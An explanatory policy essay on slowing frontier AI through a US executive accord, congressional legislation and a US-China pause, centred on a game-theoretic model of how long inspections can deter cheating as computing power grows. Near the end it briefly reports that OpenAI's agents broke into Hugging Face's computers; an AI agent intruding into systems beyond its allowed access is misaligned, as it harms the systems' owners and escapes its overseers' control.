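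On 29 September Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that this wording gives the companies no promise to break. Its author used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, where a lawyer would have changed "should" to "shall".

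The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies have the same commercial reasons to continue as before. Its one firm commitment is that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Altman suggested that these talks could include perplexity. That gives Pachocki's proposal a forum, but the accord doesn't protect companies that later agree to a limit, because it isn't a law.

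The November elections made legislation more likely. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

A bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Wiblin thinks that is probably achievable, because several Republican senators have led efforts to regulate AI. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to support the bill. Wiblin considers this hard at present unless supporters weaken the bill until it achieves little.

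Narrower measures have better prospects. Wiblin expects support in both parties for export controls, and perhaps for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. He also suggests that Congress could make companies secure their model weights against theft by China before they train more powerful models. That would be a conditional cap on training, much like the one Anthropic set itself in 2023, except that Anthropic couldn't rewrite the condition, which would also apply to its American rivals.

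## A pause between the United States and China and how long it can last

An American law can slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so the AI Futures Project has proposed that the two governments slow down together. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, a race would lead to superintelligence in 2030, but the two countries make a deal that delays it until 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

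### Plan A

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, describes a deal that would cap capability instead of computation. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies may then train stronger models there, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, once AI matches the best human experts, the countries stop raising the ceiling and use AI of that level to work on alignment.

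The planners think China would accept because it shares American worries about losing control and because, being behind, it would benefit from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the United States has a motive to refuse, since it would give up a lead. Thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists as one of the main objections that neither country would ever agree.

MIRI's draft treaty allows for a halt lasting decades, but Plan A aims to finish sooner because it expects any deal to decay. Arms treaties between rivals tend to collapse, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware.

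Hidden chips are another reason for haste. The planners expect to locate 98.5% of all chips, which would leave about 300,000 leading AI chips, and estimate that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with those. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for, so that estimate may be optimistic.

### If only one country slows down

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks whether a pause like Plan A's, which would run from 2035 to 2040, could hold. His model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

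Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is 10 units ahead. The follower gains 0.5 units a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 20% of the gap each month. It starts at 2.5 units a month, so the lead looks like four months. But if the leader stops and the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, catching up takes

ln(1 + 0.2 × 10 / 0.5) / 0.2 ≈ 8 months,

because towards the end the follower has little left to copy.

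In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and together they imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured this share directly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also thinks that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that the United States should therefore regulate at home first and then invite China to match it.

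Gan's results support this only for some kinds of regulation. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe in his scenario. In the middle column, all danger ends when the first country builds AI that outperforms top human experts, for example because that country can then protect everyone. In the last column, the other country continues until it builds such an AI too.

| Policy | Danger ends with the first country | Both countries finish |
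|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| The leader obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| The leader's researchers may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| The leader gives 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and work on safety | 7% | 79% |

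The risk ceiling slightly reduced the danger in Gan's model of a single developer, but it increases the danger when a rival is racing. It slows the leader late, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous models. A leader that pauses alone has to restart within 12 months or lose its lead. A joint pause can last longer, provided each country trusts that the other has stopped.

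### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan assigns each country a payoff for every combination of pausing and racing.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It races in secret and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| It keeps waiting while the other races | 0.6 |

The payoffs follow from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

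Without inspectors, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Inspectors change this if they discover a secret advance early enough for the other country to restart, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the other country also does better by restarting (1.0) than by waiting (0.6). The response window is the time in which a discovery still helps. For an advance by the follower, Gan sets this window equal to the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its programme.

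If inspectors discover a breach within the window with probability p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p. This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when p is about 32%, so deterrence doesn't require near-certain detection. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. This level of monitoring therefore works against a rival that weighs the odds, but gives little protection against Fudenberg and Koh's "crazy" type, which races regardless. Reducing a cheater's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and, at Gan's assumed prices, cost each country 5.2, far more than the agreement is worth.

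In Gan's model, each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so it will pay at most that much for monitoring. A shorter window makes deterrence more expensive, because inspectors have to find a breach sooner. Deterrence costs each country 0.86 with a 12-month window, and halving the window doubles the cost. The cost reaches 1.5 at 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

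### Why time runs out

During the pause, neither country improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If the follower starts to cheat after two years, its research runs four times as fast as at the start of the pause, so it takes less time to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

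| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of deterrence to each country | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time reaches the critical window in month 18.9. After that, the countries can no longer sustain the pause voluntarily, even if both have obeyed it and the gap is still as wide as on the first day. A fixed standard for inspectors also becomes inadequate as the pause goes on. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breach are quick enough at the start but too slow for a breach that begins in month 12.

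The date depends heavily on the terms of the agreement and on how similar the countries are.

| Change to the example | The pause can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
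| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in an open race, not 50% | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't begin |

Shared safety research makes the pause less dangerous, and so worth more to both countries. They are then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspectors. In Gan's example, the planned restart is in month 36, and from month 31.8 onwards a cheater could no longer catch up before it. With monitoring at half the cost, the pause doesn't break down at that point.

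A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies less on diffusion. Even if it is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half the baseline amount, an agreement between such rivals could at least begin.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. If he replaces the assumed risks with those from his own scenario, in which a race from the start brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so the threat to restart does not deter the follower.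 If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the countries have less to gain from cooperating, and at the baseline monitoring cost the pause can hold for only a few days.

It is also unclear whether catching up with a paused leader would be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. The breach matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance in a cyberattack. If only finishing first counts, the time the follower needs to catch up doesn't limit how long the pause can last.

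The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. The response window shrinks as research capacity grows, if everything else stays the same. Cheaper monitoring could offset this, and five years might be long enough to develop it. But Plan A would need improvements well beyond most of those in the table, because its pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. Even with those improvements, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each country would still race if it expected the other to.

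### Would a limit on chips stop the clock?

The window shrinks only because the stock of chips grows. If the two countries also froze their total computing power when the pause began, the catch-up time in Gan's equations would stay at about 15 months. The agreement could then last as long as the countries valued it. A freeze would also protect China against a secret American advance, which becomes faster as chips accumulate.

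A slower build-up of computing power would also make the pause last longer. If computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, the same equations imply that the catch-up time would stay above the critical window until about month 41. For the pause to last five years, computing power could double no faster than once every 17 months or so. The treaty would have to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, since newer chips are faster.

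Better algorithms could shorten the time a pause can last even if the stock of chips were frozen. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, they add effective computing power almost as fast as doubling the number of chips every seven and a half months. The two countries would therefore also need limits on research like those in MIRI's draft. Plan A mostly relies on slowing algorithms while computing power grows. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement instead prefers heavy limits on the supply of chips and guesses that these alone would often gain 15 to 30 years. That is plausible only if a shortage of chips also greatly slows the discovery of better algorithms.

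A freeze would be expensive. Chipmakers could sell little more than replacements, and customers would have to share a fixed amount of computing power while demand kept growing. Plan A depends on computing power growing. In its scenario, every American receives a yearly payment linked to computing power, and the payment rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These sums are speculative, but they show how much of the promised benefit a freeze would give up. A freeze might also hurt safety research. Gan's model can't show this effect because it assumes that the speed of safety research depends on its share of computing power, not the amount.

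The level of the freeze would be just as hard to settle. If each country kept the chips it had, the United States would lock in its advantage, and China might refuse. Letting China first build up to the American level would be the fairest division, but also one of the hardest to police, because the response window would start out too short for an agreement at Gan's baseline cost.

Inspections may achieve much the same result without a freeze. Gan assumes that a cheating follower can secretly run its whole normal research programme, but if inspections work, it can use only its undeclared chips. If those made up 1.5% of its computing power, its own research would run at about an eighth of the normal speed. By Gan's equations, it would then need nearly three years to catch up, provided it couldn't add to the hidden stock. A treaty that reliably controls how countries use declared chips could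 therefore let them keep building more. A limit on the stock would be justified mainly as a safeguard in case inspections fail.

American export controls already limit the supply of chips to China, the follower, but not to the United States, the leader. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

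In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the initial catch-up time. Halving diffusion, for example by protecting algorithms from theft, adds 2.9 months. Either would give the United States more time to respond. But if such measures also made the United States more likely to win an open race, China would have less reason to sign. In the model, raising the probability of an American win from 50% to 55% ends the pause eight months earlier.

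### Official talks since September 2026

The two governments have not announced any limit on training, chips or capability. At their summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

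Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a 10 November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he added that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

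Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rules. According to China's account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This agreement covers only how armed forces use AI, so both countries remain free to develop it, and each would find it very hard to check the other's compliance. It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

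The incident channel can't replace inspectors, because a government that was secretly breaking a pause wouldn't use it to report itself. But it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, such as if an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

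Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel quoted by VOA that September's modest results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. The planned exchange on testing is the part most relevant to a cap, because under Plan A the two countries would have to agree on whether a model exceeds the ceiling, which requires a common way to measure what it can do.
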